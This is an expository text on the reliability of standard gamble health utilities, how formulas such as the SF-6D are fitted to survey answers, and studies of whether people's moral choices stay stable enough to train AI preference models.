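Suppose four patients value the same illness twice, a month apart. The table gives their first answers and three possible sets of second answers.

| Patient | First interview | Second interview: answers trade places | Second interview: everyone drops by 0.10 | Second interview: almost no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
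| Eve | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Finn | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Grace | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

If the patients' answers swap, the average stays at 0.75, but each patient's answer changes by 0.20 and the two who gave the lowest answers now give the highest. A health service that needs only the average would be unaffected, but a system that advises Dan on his own treatment would be using the wrong number. If every answer drops by 0.10, the average drops too, but the patients keep their order, so a researcher could still tell who minds the illness most. The average, the order and the individual answers all hold only in the last column.

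Researchers usually summarise individual stability with the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. In its common form, it is the share of the variation in people's answers that comes from lasting differences between them rather than changes within each person. The ICC is 1 when everyone repeats their first answer exactly and 0 when a person's first answer doesn't help predict their second. Some versions count a change shared by everyone as error, and others ignore it. When all four patients' answers drop by 0.10, the ICC is 0.77 in the first kind and 1 in the second.

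An ICC also depends on how much people's answers differ from one another. The typical error in a single answer is the standard deviation of people's answers multiplied by √(1 − ICC). If the standard deviation is 0.20 and the ICC is 0.60, the error is 0.20 × √0.40, or about 0.13. In a group with a standard deviation of 0.30, the same error would give an ICC of about 0.82, although nobody would be answering more consistently. For a training target, the error in utility units is therefore more informative than the ICC.

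### Standard gambles repeated after weeks or months

People can give very consistent answers about their own health. In *Paper standard gamble* (Ross, Littenberg and colleagues, 2003), 184 prostate cancer patients filled in a one-page standard gamble about their current health twice, at least two weeks apart. Their answers had a concordance correlation of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.94). This coefficient is similar to the ICC and counts a change shared by all patients as error. In a separate test with 64 men, the average scores from the paper form and the usual standard gamble differed by only 0.007. Knowing their own health well probably helped patients answer consistently, though some may also have remembered what they wrote the first time.

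People give less consistent answers about imaginary health states. In *The stability of utility scores* (2004), Feeny, Blanchard and colleagues followed patients who had a hip replacement. At several points before and after surgery, the patients used standard gambles to value their own health and descriptions of mild, moderate and severe osteoarthritis. The average values for the three descriptions were 0.69, 0.61 and 0.41, and they generally stayed the same over time. But the ICCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.62, so between 38% and 51% of the variation in answers came from something other than lasting differences between patients.

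Over the same period, the average value of the patients' own health rose from 0.59 to 0.76. It was slightly below the value of moderate osteoarthritis before surgery and above that of mild osteoarthritis afterwards. Greater caution about gambles should have raised the values of the three descriptions too, but they did not rise, so the increase probably reflects better health. The standard gamble can therefore detect a real improvement in a group, even when many of its members give inconsistent answers about the same description.

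A smaller retest makes it possible to estimate the error in utility units. Kharroubi, Beyh and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of Valuing the Arabic Version of SF-6D*, interviewed 126 people at the American University of Beirut and re-interviewed 21 of them a few weeks later. Each person valued eight SF-6D states, including the pits, so the retest gave 168 pairs of answers. The average change was only 0.009, and the ICC was 0.667 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 0.75). The individual error can be calculated in three steps from the t statistic of 0.549 published for the test of whether the average had changed.

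1. The t statistic is the average change divided by its standard error, so the standard error is 0.0092 / 0.549, or 0.0168.
2. Multiplying the standard error by √168 gives the standard deviation of the changes, about 0.22.
3. Each change combines the errors of two interviews. If those errors are independent and equally large, the error in one interview is 0.22 / √2, or about 0.15.

An error of 0.15 amounts to 1.5 QALYs over ten years. For one person, it is as large as the difference Lenert and colleagues found between search procedures. If the changes follow a bell curve, about a third are larger than 0.22. The estimate comes from only 21 people, most of them probably well educated, since 89% of the full sample had a university degree. It is also a single figure for all eight states, although people may be more consistent about mild states than severe ones.

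Six of the 21 people also changed their minds about which state was worst. In one interview they ranked the pits last, and in the other they ranked another severe state below it, even though no other SF-6D state can logically be worse than the pits. Each of the 21 people ranked the same state best in both interviews.

*The standard gamble demonstrated lower reliability than the feeling thermometer* (Puhan, Guyatt and colleagues, 2005) reports a study of 81 patients with chronic lung disease. Before and after a three-month rehabilitation programme, they valued descriptions of mild, moderate and severe lung disease using a standard gamble and a feeling thermometer, which is a rating scale drawn as a thermometer. On the thermometer, 64.2% of the ratings were in the correct order both times, compared with only 11.3% in the standard gamble.

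The ICC was 0.37 for the gamble and 0.47 for the thermometer, but these figures are not comparable with those from the hip patients. Puhan and colleagues counted differences between the three disease states as signal and differences between patients as noise, so their coefficient falls when patients disagree with each other, even if each patient is perfectly consistent. The figures for correct order don't have this problem. Ties might explain some of the failures, since a patient who refuses every gamble gives all three states the same value, but tied answers are no more useful to a value model than answers in the wrong order.

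People seem to repeat a ranking more consistently when they are asked for one directly than when it is derived from their time trade-off values. *Reconsidering the use of rankings in the valuation of health states* reports an average intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.90 for direct rankings and 0.74 for time trade-off values. Converting the time trade-off values into rankings raised the figure only to 0.78, so most of the advantage of direct ranking doesn't come from ignoring the distances between states. Putting states in order may simply be easier than valuing them one at a time.

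### How far averaging helps

Group averages can be stable even when most individual answers are not. *Test-retest reliability of the Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF) approach* examines a different way of measuring utilities, in which each person builds a scoring formula online by stating how much each kind of health problem matters. It compares the 36 deductions in people's formulas with those they gave two weeks later. Individual agreement was poor for 23 of the deductions and moderate for 12, but the average deduction was 0.08 both times, and the group's figure for each kind of problem changed by only 0.004 on average.

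The same arithmetic applies to the standard gamble. With an individual error of 0.15, the average answer of 100 people would have a random error of about 0.015, not counting sampling error. That is small for a value model of a whole population, but a model of one person would need nine interviews to reduce the error to 0.05, and nine would be enough only if the errors were independent. In practice, people remember earlier answers, get tired and sometimes change their minds.

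The average answer can also change over time. In *Test-retest reliability of willingness to pay* (2006), a random sample of the population said three times in five weeks how much they would pay for an imaginary health service intervention. The average changed significantly between the first and second interviews. The question was about money, so the result may not apply to gambles, but it is a reason to check whether the average is stable as well as the individual answers.

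### Agreement between people and between methods

"Reliability" can also mean agreement between people. Krabbe and colleagues used the word this way in an experiment where 104 students in Rotterdam valued 13 health states by standard gamble, time trade-off, rating scale, willingness to pay and paired comparisons. The students attended two sessions ten days apart but answered each standard gamble only once, so the experiment can't show whether they would give the same answers again.

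Its reliability coefficient is the share of the variation in the answers that comes from differences between the health states. It would be 1 if all the students agreed on the value of each state.

| Source of variation | Rating scale | Time trade-off | Standard gamble | Willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between health states | 77.0% | 64.6% | 57.6% | 48.9% |
| Some students giving higher values overall | 5.5% | 9.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
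| Everything else | 17.6% | 25.5% | 30.6% | 19.7% |

The last row mixes random error with real differences in taste, such as one student minding pain more than another and immobility less. Each student answered only once, so nobody can separate the two. A low coefficient is therefore not necessarily a fault in the standard gamble, because people who disagree about health should give different answers.

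Illogical answers are better evidence of error. In 43 pairs of states, one state was better in at least one respect and no worse in any other. Students gave the better state a lower value in 4.6% of comparisons when they used the standard gamble, 4.3% with the time trade-off and 2.0% with the rating scale. For the standard gamble, the rate rose to 21.6% when the two states differed by just one level on one dimension. So even within one session, students often misordered states that differed slightly, but rarely those that differed a lot.

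The averages in this experiment also hid how weakly the two methods agreed for individual students. Across the 13 states, the average standard gamble values and average ratings had a correlation of 0.96 and put the states in almost the same order. But the correlation between individual students' standard gamble values and ratings of the same state was only 0.22, so a student who gave an illness a high rating was only slightly more likely than other students to give it a high utility.

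The individual correlation between the standard gamble and the time trade-off was 0.69, perhaps because both methods require people to give something up. But students answered both sets of questions in the second session, ten days after giving their ratings, so timing could explain part of the difference. It can't explain all of it, because students gave their ratings and willingness to pay in the same session, and the individual correlation between those was only 0.25.

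### Whether attitudes to risk last

A change in a person's standard gamble answer could reflect a change in how they feel about the illness or about taking risks. If attitudes to risk were stable, researchers could measure each person's attitude once and use it to interpret all their later answers. That would also make it easier to follow Thoma's proposal to measure risk attitudes separately.

Research outside health economics suggests that this would be difficult. In 2017 the psychologist Andreas Pedroni and colleagues reported that 1,507 people did not show consistent risk preferences across six tasks, so someone who was cautious in one could be bold in another. A later meta-analysis by Bagaini and colleagues found that people's self-reported willingness to take risks was more stable over time than their behaviour in such tasks, and that different measures agreed poorly.

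A standard gamble is closer to the behavioural tasks than to the self-descriptions, so a correction based on someone's choices about money, or even on a different kind of question about health, may not fit that person's standard gamble answers. This is a problem for the individual corrections that Lipman, Brouwer and Attema tried, even though their corrected averages agreed.

### Moral choices collected for AI

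AI developers have begun to study the same problem, because they often fit models to preferences they collect only once. In two connected projects on kidney transplants, participants chose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. These were pairwise choices rather than standard gambles, and participants were deciding about strangers, whereas a standard gamble is usually about one's own life.

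The smaller project, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), consists of two experiments, with 19 and 52 people in the analysis. Participants made 60 choices between patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the choices reappeared in every session, with the patients or their characteristics listed in a different order so that participants would be less likely to recognise them. In the second experiment, the patients differed in the years of life they would gain, their elderly dependents, their time on the waiting list, how much they could work afterwards and how overweight they were.

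Boerstler and colleagues defined stability as the share of times a person made their most frequent choice. Someone who picked the same patient eight times out of ten was 80% stable, and someone who chose at random would score only slightly above 50%. When almost everyone agreed on who should get the kidney, stability was about 99%. For the three contested choices in the second experiment, it was 86% to 88%. Only 5 of the 52 people were perfectly stable on all six choices.

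These figures make people look more consistent than a retest would. If a person chooses patient A on 86% of occasions, independently each time, two of their answers will differ 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). A developer who collects one answer from this person will record the choice they make less often 14% of the time.

Haste doesn't seem to explain the unstable answers. In the contested cases, people took longer over answers that went against their usual choice. In one case, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 for the usual choice. People also had to confirm every choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. Answers were less stable when the two patients were closer in a person's own priorities, which the researchers estimated from all that person's choices. This closeness predicted stability better than the number of differences between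 the patients, which explained little.

The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second experiment, two models of the same person agreed on 79.6% of pairs on average, only slightly more than the 73.4% for models of two different people. Some of the disagreement between models of the same person comes from fitting each model to just one session. When the researchers simulated people who always followed a fixed rule, models from different sessions still agreed on only 88.6% of pairs. Real change or inconsistency probably accounts for the 9 percentage points between 79.6% and 88.6%.

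In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with far more people. Of 1,410 participants, 404 completed at least three of the five sessions and passed all the attention checks. Each session again had 60 choices, and six choices appeared twice in every session. The patients now had eight characteristics, including their number of children, past violent crimes and the chance that their body would reject the kidney. In the easiest repeated cases, seven characteristics favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the hardest, four favoured each.

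People departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case, and did so more often in cases with more trade-offs. The analysis included only people who stayed for several sessions and passed every check, so the full group may have been less consistent.

Keswani and colleagues then tested how well models predicted choices they had not been trained on. They divided people by how stable their answers were and by how much the models fitted to their separate sessions agreed. Neural networks that were each trained on one person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both. A GPT-2 language model trained on everyone's choices had a gap of 5 points, but it made more errors than the personal models for every group.

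Part of this gap is unavoidable. If someone departs from their usual choice in 20% of hard cases, a model that always predicts their usual choice will be wrong in 20% of them. The grouping method probably also widens the gap, since people whose choices are hard to model will tend to have session models that disagree. The result therefore doesn't show that the models learned the wrong preferences. A test over time gives stronger evidence of change. For the most unstable group, models trained on one session made more errors on sessions further away in time, in three out of four comparisons. Random noise alone would have kept the error rate constant.

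People also seemed to change in different ways. Those with stable answers relied more and more on the characteristic that mattered most to them, while the most unstable group kept using many characteristics but weighted them differently from session to session. Keswani and colleagues point out that relying on fewer characteristics could be a sign of tiredness or of someone working out what they really think, and that it's impossible to tell which from the choices alone. Which version of a person's preferences a model should follow is a separate question.

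### What the kidney choices imply for gambles

A ping-pong interview is also a series of pairwise choices, and the last ones, near the person's indifference point, determine the recorded utility. If people are as inconsistent about close gambles as they are about close kidney cases, these answers will be the least reliable. Boerstler and colleagues describe the same problem for any method that looks for the point where a person's choice switches, because people answer the most informative questions least consistently.

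Easy questions can't simply be dropped, however. When Krabbe and colleagues tried paired comparisons, they skipped the 43 of 78 possible pairs in which one state was plainly better. The remaining 35 did not produce a usable scale, because minor changes in the data rearranged it, and the researchers did not report the values.

The Beirut error of 0.15 suggests that people are inconsistent about close choices over a wider range than, say, between a 78% and an 82% chance of full health. Inconsistency within such a narrow range would do little harm. Either people find a broad range of gambles about equally attractive, or their indifference point moves between interviews. An interviewer could try to distinguish these explanations by offering the same few gambles several times in one session and again a month later. Answers would vary within a session if the range is broad, but mainly between sessions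 if the indifference point moves.

Choosing each question based on the previous answers, as ping-pong does, may also work badly when preferences change. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which this approach did no better than asking random questions when preferences changed drastically and the cases had many characteristics.

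### Comparing utilities with actual treatment decisions

Stable answers would be more useful if they also predicted what patients do. The hip replacement patients had chosen to have surgery, so their utilities can be roughly checked against that choice. Suppose death is 0 and full health is 1, as usual, and the patients correctly expected their health to improve from 0.59 to 0.76. A patient with these average values should accept surgery if (1 − r) × 0.76 is greater than 0.59, where r is the risk of death. This holds for risks up to about 22%, far above the real risk of dying from a hip replacement, so the decision to have surgery is consistent with the utilities.

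But almost any utilities would have passed this test. If patients had expected surgery to raise the value of their health only from 0.59 to 0.61, then by the same calculation, surgery would still have been worth a 3% risk of death. All the patients had the operation, so they couldn't be compared with people who refused it. Morrison's students came closer to a real test when they chose between an injury and the gamble they had called equally good a week earlier, but they were only imagining the injuries.

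A more demanding test needs a decision whose benefits and risks are nearly balanced, so that some patients accept the treatment and others refuse. Researchers would have to record the utilities before the patients decide, because someone who has already agreed to an operation may describe their illness as worse to justify that choice. They would also need to know what each patient believes about the risks, since a patient who underestimates an operation's risks could accept it without contradicting their utility.

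Even then, retest error would produce some mismatches. Suppose a patient's answers average 0.60 over many interviews, with an error of 0.15 each time, and a treatment offers a 70% chance of full health and a 30% chance of death. According to their average answer, the patient should accept. But in about a quarter of interviews, they would give an answer above 0.70, which would wrongly predict a refusal. A researcher who interviewed each patient only once could not tell whether such a patient had acted against their preferences or had given an unusually high answer that day.

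## Formulas fitted to survey answers

An error of 0.15 in one interview matters less when researchers pool hundreds of interviews. Since the 1990s, health economists have pooled them by fitting value models, with the standard gamble answers as training targets.

### The SF-6D formula

The SF-6D began as a way to get utilities from the SF-36, a health questionnaire that many clinical trials use. Brazier and colleagues point out that the questionnaire's ordinary scores treat every step between answers as equal and give difficulty with walking the same weight as difficulty with stairs. Such scores can't show whether less pain would make up for less energy.

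The researchers surveyed 249 states. They needed at least 49 to estimate a separate effect for each level of each dimension, and added 200 more, spread across mild, moderate and severe states, to look for effects of combined problems and to check predictions. Interviewers completed 836 interviews, but the analysis covers only 611 people and 3,518 answers, about 14 per state. The researchers dropped 130 people who had not valued the worst state, because chaining requires that value, and 9 who had skipped at least two states. They also dropped 86 people who gave all five of their other states the same value, which they took as a sign of misunderstanding, though some of these people may have refused every gamble. The excluded people were older on average and had fewer qualifications.

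The recommended formula predicts the average value of a state:

score = 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ + d₅ + d₆) − m

Each d is the deduction for one dimension and is zero at the best level. The last term, m, is 0.070 if at least one dimension is at a severe level and zero otherwise. The researchers used regression to find the deductions that minimize the squared error between the predictions and the 249 observed averages. They fixed the starting value at 1 so that full health would score 1. When they estimated the starting value by regression instead, full health scored only about 0.83, although the 13 people who valued that state gave it an average of 0.99.

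The table scores one state by hand.

| Dimension | Description | Deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Physical functioning | Limited a little in vigorous activities | 0.053 |
| Role limitations | Limited in kind of work, and accomplishes less for emotional reasons | 0.050 |
| Social functioning | No limits | 0 |
| Pain | Interferes extremely with normal work | 0.167 |
| Mental health | Tense or low some of the time | 0.042 |
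| Vitality | A lot of energy none of the time | 0.091 |
| Any dimension at a severe level | Yes | 0.070 |
| Total | | 0.473 |

The score is 1 − 0.473, or 0.527. The 17 people who valued this state gave it an average of 0.54.

### Errors in the formula

The formula is usually less accurate than that. Its mean absolute error across the 249 states is 0.073, and it is off by more than 0.10 for 51 of them. But the observed averages are also imprecise. Answers for the same state typically had a standard deviation of about 0.3, so an average of 14 answers has a standard error of about 0.08. Even a perfect formula would differ from such averages by about 0.065 on average, so most of the 0.073 could be noise in the survey.

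The errors for severe states are harder to dismiss. The formula gives a value of 0.367 to the state with the lowest survey average, 0.10. If the survey figure is right, a cure that restores someone in that state to full health for ten years gains 9 QALYs, but the formula puts the gain at 6.3. Brazier and colleagues found that every model they tried tended to overvalue poor health, including versions with extra terms for combined problems.

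Part of the pattern arises because they sorted the states by their observed averages, and the lowest states on such a list include some that happened to get unusually low answers. Only eight people valued the state that averaged 0.10. Brazier and colleagues publish averages for 50 of the states, and the formula scores all nine of the lowest too high, by 0.12 on average. If we instead pick severe states by their descriptions, using the seven with the highest total of level numbers, the formula is too high by only 0.06 on average. The overvaluation seems real but smaller than the sorted list suggests.

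Some deductions are also smaller for a worse level of health than for a better one. The deduction is 0.086 for having a lot of energy "most of the time", but 0.061 for having it only "some of the time". Under this formula, that loss of energy counts as a gain of 0.025 QALYs a year. Brazier and colleagues thought these reversals had no serious effect on the model as a whole, except that it would be less sensitive to mild problems. A later version removed them by giving some neighbouring levels the same deduction, which made the formula even less sensitive, according to Mukuria, Rowen and colleagues (2025) in *The Short Form 6 Dimensions (SF-6D)*. Scores in that version run from 0.301 to 1.

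### Multiplying instead of adding

The Health Utilities Index, developed at McMaster University in Canada, uses fewer gambles. Its developers, who included George Torrance, asked people to rate health states on a scale and to value some of them by standard gamble as well. They fitted a curve to the states valued both ways, then used it to convert the other ratings into gamble utilities. This step calls for caution because in Bleichrodt and Johannesson's experiment the conversion changed with the health state, its duration and the other states on the list.

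The third version of the index describes health by eight attributes: vision, hearing, speech, walking, use of the hands, emotion, cognition and pain. With five or six levels each, they make 972,000 possible states. Each level has a multiplier, b, which is 1 when there is no problem:

utility = 1.371 × (b₁ × b₂ × … × b₈) − 0.371

Under this formula, a new problem lowers utility less when a person already has others. The worst level of pain has a multiplier of 0.55. It lowers utility from 1 to 0.38 for someone who is otherwise healthy, a loss of 0.62. It lowers utility from 0.41 to 0.06 for someone whose other problems already multiply to 0.57, a loss of 0.35. The SF-6D formula accounts for combined problems more crudely. The worst pain lowers utility by 0.237 if nothing else is severe and by 0.167 if something else is, because the formula subtracts the extra 0.070 for severe problems only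 once.

The multiplication follows from an assumption called utility independence. For example, a person's choices between gambles on pain must not depend on how well they see, as long as their eyesight is the same whichever gamble they choose. If the same holds for every group of attributes, the utility function must be either a sum or a product of this kind. Researchers then need only the values of the separate levels and of a few combinations.

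Those combinations usually include "corner states", in which one attribute is at its worst and the rest are at their best. Brazier and colleagues decided against this approach for the SF-6D because its dimensions overlap. Few respondents would believe in a person whose health stops all social activity but causes no pain, low mood or other limits.

The choice between adding and multiplying is separate from the choice of questions. In *Health State Values for the HUI 2 descriptive system* (2003), McCabe, Stevens and colleagues used standard gambles directly to value states from the second version of the index, designed for children. They then fitted a statistical model to the British public's answers, as Brazier and colleagues had done for the SF-6D.

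### A more flexible model of the same answers

Kharroubi, O'Hagan and Brazier (2005), in *Estimating Utilities from individual health preference data*, returned to the answers of the 611 SF-6D respondents with a model that makes weaker assumptions about how health problems combine. It also treats differences between people in another way. In the usual regression, a person who gives high values adds the same amount to every state, even full health. In the new model, each person has a factor, k, that multiplies the distance from full health:

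person's value = 1 − k × (1 − u)

Here u is the median person's utility for the state. Suppose two states have median utilities of 0.80 and 0.40. Someone with a factor of 1.5 values them at 0.70 and 0.10, while someone with a factor of 0.5 values them at 0.90 and 0.70. Both value full health at 1, and they disagree more about the worse state. The survey answers also vary more for worse states, with a standard deviation of 0.02 for full health and often more than 0.4 for severe states.

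The model is also nonparametric, which means u does not have to follow a fixed equation. It starts with a straight line relating the levels to u, then lets each state's utility depart from that line, with the one restriction that similar states should have similar departures. If people dislike a certain combination of pain and low mood more than the line predicts, the model also lowers its estimates for similar states. The method is Bayesian because it starts with these assumptions and revises them using the survey answers.

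Mukuria and colleagues report that the new scores differ from the original ones by 0.11 on average across the 249 states. The difference is 0.01 for the mildest state and 0.25 for the worst, which amounts to 2.5 QALYs over ten years. Both models used the same survey, so the gap comes entirely from the statistical methods.

A good way to tell which of two models is more accurate is to hide some health states from both and see which predicts them better. Kharroubi and McCabe (2006), in *Modelling health state preference data using a non-parametric Bayesian method*, did this with a British survey for the Health Utilities Index in which 199 people valued 51 states. They measured error as the square root of the average squared error, which gives large errors extra weight.

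| Test | Conventional regression | Flexible model |
|---|---|---|
| All 51 states, used to fit the models | 0.060 | 0.055 |
| 10 hidden states, models fitted to the other 41 | 0.090 | 0.050 |

The flexible model was only slightly more accurate than the regression on the states used to fit it, but its error on states held out from fitting was almost half the regression's. It can draw on similar states when data are scarce, which is useful because interviews are expensive. However, only ten states were held out, and the model did badly on one of the 51. In that state, a child could run and jump normally but needed equipment to eat, wash or dress. Only nine people had valued it, and Kharroubi and McCabe suspect that respondents could not picture it.

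A more flexible formula still describes only the population surveyed. Kharroubi, Brazier and O'Hagan (2007), in *Modelling covariates for the SF-6D standard gamble health state preference data*, found that adjusting for the characteristics of British respondents made little difference to the average values. The country mattered more, as people in Hong Kong gave meaningfully higher values than people in the United Kingdom to most of the selected states in *A Comparison of Hong Kong and United Kingdom SF-6D Health States Valuations*.

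### Utilities for life satisfaction

Researchers can also use this approach outside health and fit a separate function to each person. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Utilities of Life Satisfaction Reveal Inequality Aversion Unrelated to Political Alignment*, recruited 300 people online in the UK, with quotas for age, sex and political party, and analysed answers from 297. Participants read about five imaginary lives, ranging from someone who loved their job, family and sport to someone who was always lonely and too ill to work or visit friends. On the usual 0 to 10 scale of life satisfaction, the median ratings from best to worst were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2.

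Four gambles linked the lives in a chain. In each, participants could have one life for certain or gamble between the next better and the next worse, with death as the worse outcome at the bottom of the chain. The survey first offered a gamble with a 1 in 2 chance of the worse outcome. Each time a participant refused, the survey lowered the chance, to 1 in 5, 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and so on, down to 1 in a million. Four extra gambles, most of them between lives further apart, tested whether one set of utilities could account for the choices in all eight.

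By a common rule of thumb, the utilities fitted the choices well for 53% of participants. The test was fairly lenient, because the researchers fitted each person's utilities to all eight gambles instead of using four to predict the others. About 13% of participants could not complete every gamble about their own lives. Some said they lacked context or were uncomfortable with choices about death.

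To describe the curvature of the utilities, Cooper and colleagues divide the utility at stake if a gamble goes badly by the utility to be gained if it goes well. The ratio is 1 if every step on the scale is worth the same. The median was 2.2 for all four gambles. Someone with that ratio at every step would have these utilities, with death at 0:

| Life satisfaction | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
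| Utility | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1 |

For this person, going from 2 to 4 adds over ten times as much utility as going from 8 to 10. But the survey's odds were too coarse to establish that figure. A participant who refused a 1 in 2 chance of the worse life and accepted 1 in 5 got a ratio of 2.2 because the researchers took a midpoint between the two. The true ratio could be anywhere from 1 to 4. Comparing the bottom step with the top one means multiplying three such ratios, so the bottom step could be worth anywhere from 1 to 64 times as much. The extra gambles narrow this range only for people whose answers are consistent with each other.

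Cooper and colleagues do not correct for loss aversion. They argue that it would be bold to tell voters that a statistical model knows their preferences better than they do, and they leave readers to decide whether respondents' caution is real or a bias. Correcting for loss aversion would reduce a measured ratio of 2.2 to 0.98 if people treat the certain life as their reference point and weigh losses 2.25 times as much as gains, which is Tversky and Kahneman's estimate. The median person's utilities would then lie almost on a straight line.

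The researchers did test the effect of probability weighting. They used the curves to find the level of life satisfaction that, if everyone had it, would be as good as Britain's actual spread, which averages 7.45. Depending on the calculation, this level was 0.46 to 1.76 points below the average. With typical probability weighting, the gap shrank to between 0.30 and 0.74 points. This check is rough because the researchers found no measurements of how people weight probabilities below 1% and had to extrapolate. Adding probability weighting did not make the models fit the choices better overall.

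The largest reductions came from a separate set of gambles, in which participants chose a policy for a whole society without knowing whether they would gain or lose. When the gambles did not involve death, 73% of participants were more cautious for society than for themselves. A value model trained on people's choices about their own lives would therefore take more risks with a population than most of these participants would want.

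### Averages, individuals and shared errors

A formula can predict average answers well but individual answers poorly. In the SF-6D survey, models fitted to the averages account for between half and three-fifths of the variation between states, but models fitted to individual answers account for only a fifth of the variation. The formula gives one severe state a score of 0.42, close to the observed average of 0.38, but the 16 values in that average ranged from −0.85 to 1.00. The formula also never gives a score below zero, although 166 of the 611 respondents did not consider the worst state better than death.

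Adding a personal factor helps only partly. Kharroubi and McCabe's flexible model estimated one for each respondent, but its error on individual answers was still 0.23, by the same measure as before. If these respondents were as inconsistent as the people re-interviewed in Beirut, whose error was 0.15, inconsistency would explain a little under half of the squared error. The rest could be differences in taste that a single factor can't capture, such as one person minding pain most and another immobility.

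Pooling can also hide people whose answers do not fit any utility. Robinson, Spencer and Moffatt (2012), in *The use of risk-based discrete choice experiments to capture preferences*, gave 59 students pairs of risky treatments, including six pairs meant to narrow down each student's utility for one health state. For example, a student who preferred a 50% chance of the state to a 10% chance of death valued the state above 0.80, and so should also have preferred a 40% chance of the state to a 20% chance of death, which requires only a value above 0.50. Of the 59 students, 22 gave inconsistent answers, but a model fitted to the whole group's choices would still produce a utility for the state.

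An error that everyone shares is harder to detect, because the formula reproduces it. Suppose the interview makes people too cautious, so that every answer moves 30% of the way towards 1. An answer of 0.50 becomes 0.65, and an answer of 0 becomes 0.30. The regression would then make every deduction 30% smaller. It would rank the states in the same order and explain the same share of the variation. Its average error would fall from 0.073 to 0.051, so the biased formula would look more accurate than the unbiased one. Testing the formula on states left out of the regression would not reveal the problem, because people valued those states in the same kind of interview. Researchers can find a shared error only by comparing the scores with something outside the survey, such as another method or people's actual decisions.

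### Why official value sets use other questions

An official value set is the list of scores or deductions that a country's analysts use to calculate QALYs. Researchers used standard gambles to produce the value sets for the first version of the SF-6D in the UK, Hong Kong, Japan, Lebanon, Portugal and Brazil. The developers published a second version with clearer descriptions in 2020. None of the general-population value sets that Mukuria and colleagues list for the second version uses the standard gamble.

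Most of these formulas are fitted to discrete choice experiments, in which people choose between described options. A statistical model infers the values from how often people pick each one. For the UK value set, 3,014 people compared health states that lasted for different lengths of time. Every option was a certain outcome, and some questions offered immediate death as a third option. If respondents split evenly between ten years with an illness and six years in full health, the illness would score about 0.60.

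Mukuria and colleagues, several of whom helped develop the SF-6D, give three main reasons for the change. Respondents can find it hard to follow a series of changing probabilities. Standard gambles also give rather high values to poor health. Mukuria and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion, and chaining may raise these values further. And people can answer choice questions online, which costs less than interviews at home.

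The new method greatly widened the scale. The worst state scores 0.301 in the first UK value set and −0.574 in the second. That gap is about twelve times the original formula's average error, although the new descriptions may account for some of it. Spanish researchers also widened the range, but they kept a question about risk. Their paper, *Breaking the Floor of the SF-6D Utility Function*, used lottery equivalents, in which both options are risky. The resulting formula can register improvements among people in very poor health.

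As of 2024, the recommended questionnaire in England and Wales was the EQ-5D, with the SF-6D as a possible alternative where the EQ-5D does not work well. EQ-5D value sets are commonly based on the time trade-off. The Polish and Irish sets, for example, use a version called the composite time trade-off, as *Use of a Non-parametric Bayesian Method to Model Health State Preferences* describes.

These methods also have faults. A team in mainland China tried both choice experiments and the time trade-off for the new SF-6D, and recommended the time trade-off values because the choice data contained logical inconsistencies. Both methods also leave out attitudes to risk, and Gafni considered including them a reason to use the standard gamble. A discrete choice experiment can supply a score for a population, but it generally does not find any one person's indifference point, so a doctor who wants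 to know whether Ben would accept a 15% risk of death still has to ask him.

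## Computer systems that learn utilities from gamble answers

Asking Ben about one operation is quick, but a medical decision can involve dozens of outcomes, and few patients would sit through a gamble interview about each. Since the 1990s, computer scientists have built systems that ask a few questions and estimate the rest from other people's answers.

### Grouping patients by the advice they need

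Researchers at Stanford University began with prenatal testing for Down's syndrome. The two available tests, chorionic villus sampling and amniocentesis, both carried a risk of miscarriage. Chorionic villus sampling was more accurate and could be done earlier in pregnancy, but it was riskier. Doctors commonly recommended testing to all women over 35, although the best choice also depended on how a woman felt about miscarriage, termination and having a child with Down's syndrome.

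The data came from interviews in San Francisco with 70 women who had not yet decided on a test. Chajewska and Koller (2000) report in *Utilities as Random Variables* that the women valued 22 outcomes, both by standard gamble and on a rating scale. Only 51 completed the whole interview. Interviewers covered about ten outcomes an hour, so the 108 outcomes in the Stanford team's fuller model would take almost eleven hours. Practitioners told Chajewska and Koller that contradictory answers became much more common after the first few questions, as people tired.

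In *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem*, Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues (1998) used 55 of the women's records so that new patients would not need full interviews. The best outcome, with utility 1, was a healthy pregnancy and a healthy baby, in which the woman knew throughout that the baby was unaffected. The worst, with utility 0, was the woman's death. Their system works in five steps.

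1. For each woman on record, it finds the plan with the highest expected utility. A plan specifies which test to have, if any, and what to do after each result.
2. It calculates what each woman would lose by following the plan that is best for another. This utility loss is the expected utility of her own best plan minus that of the other woman's, both measured with her own utilities.
3. It starts with every woman in a separate group and repeatedly merges the two groups with the smallest average loss between them. The representative of each group is the woman whose plan would cost the other members least.
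4. It builds a tree of yes-or-no questions that sorts the women into their groups. Each question compares two outcomes, or one outcome with a gamble at a fixed probability.
5. A new patient answers questions until she reaches a group, and the system recommends the best plan for that group's representative.

This method ignores differences between women that would not change the advice. Of the 18 possible plans, only four were best for anyone in the database. A teenager had to answer at most six questions and a 45-year-old at most five. The teenagers' questions were mostly about having a child with Down's syndrome without having been tested. This is so rare at that age that only an extreme view of it would change the plan. For 45-year-olds, attitudes to miscarriage and abortion mattered more.

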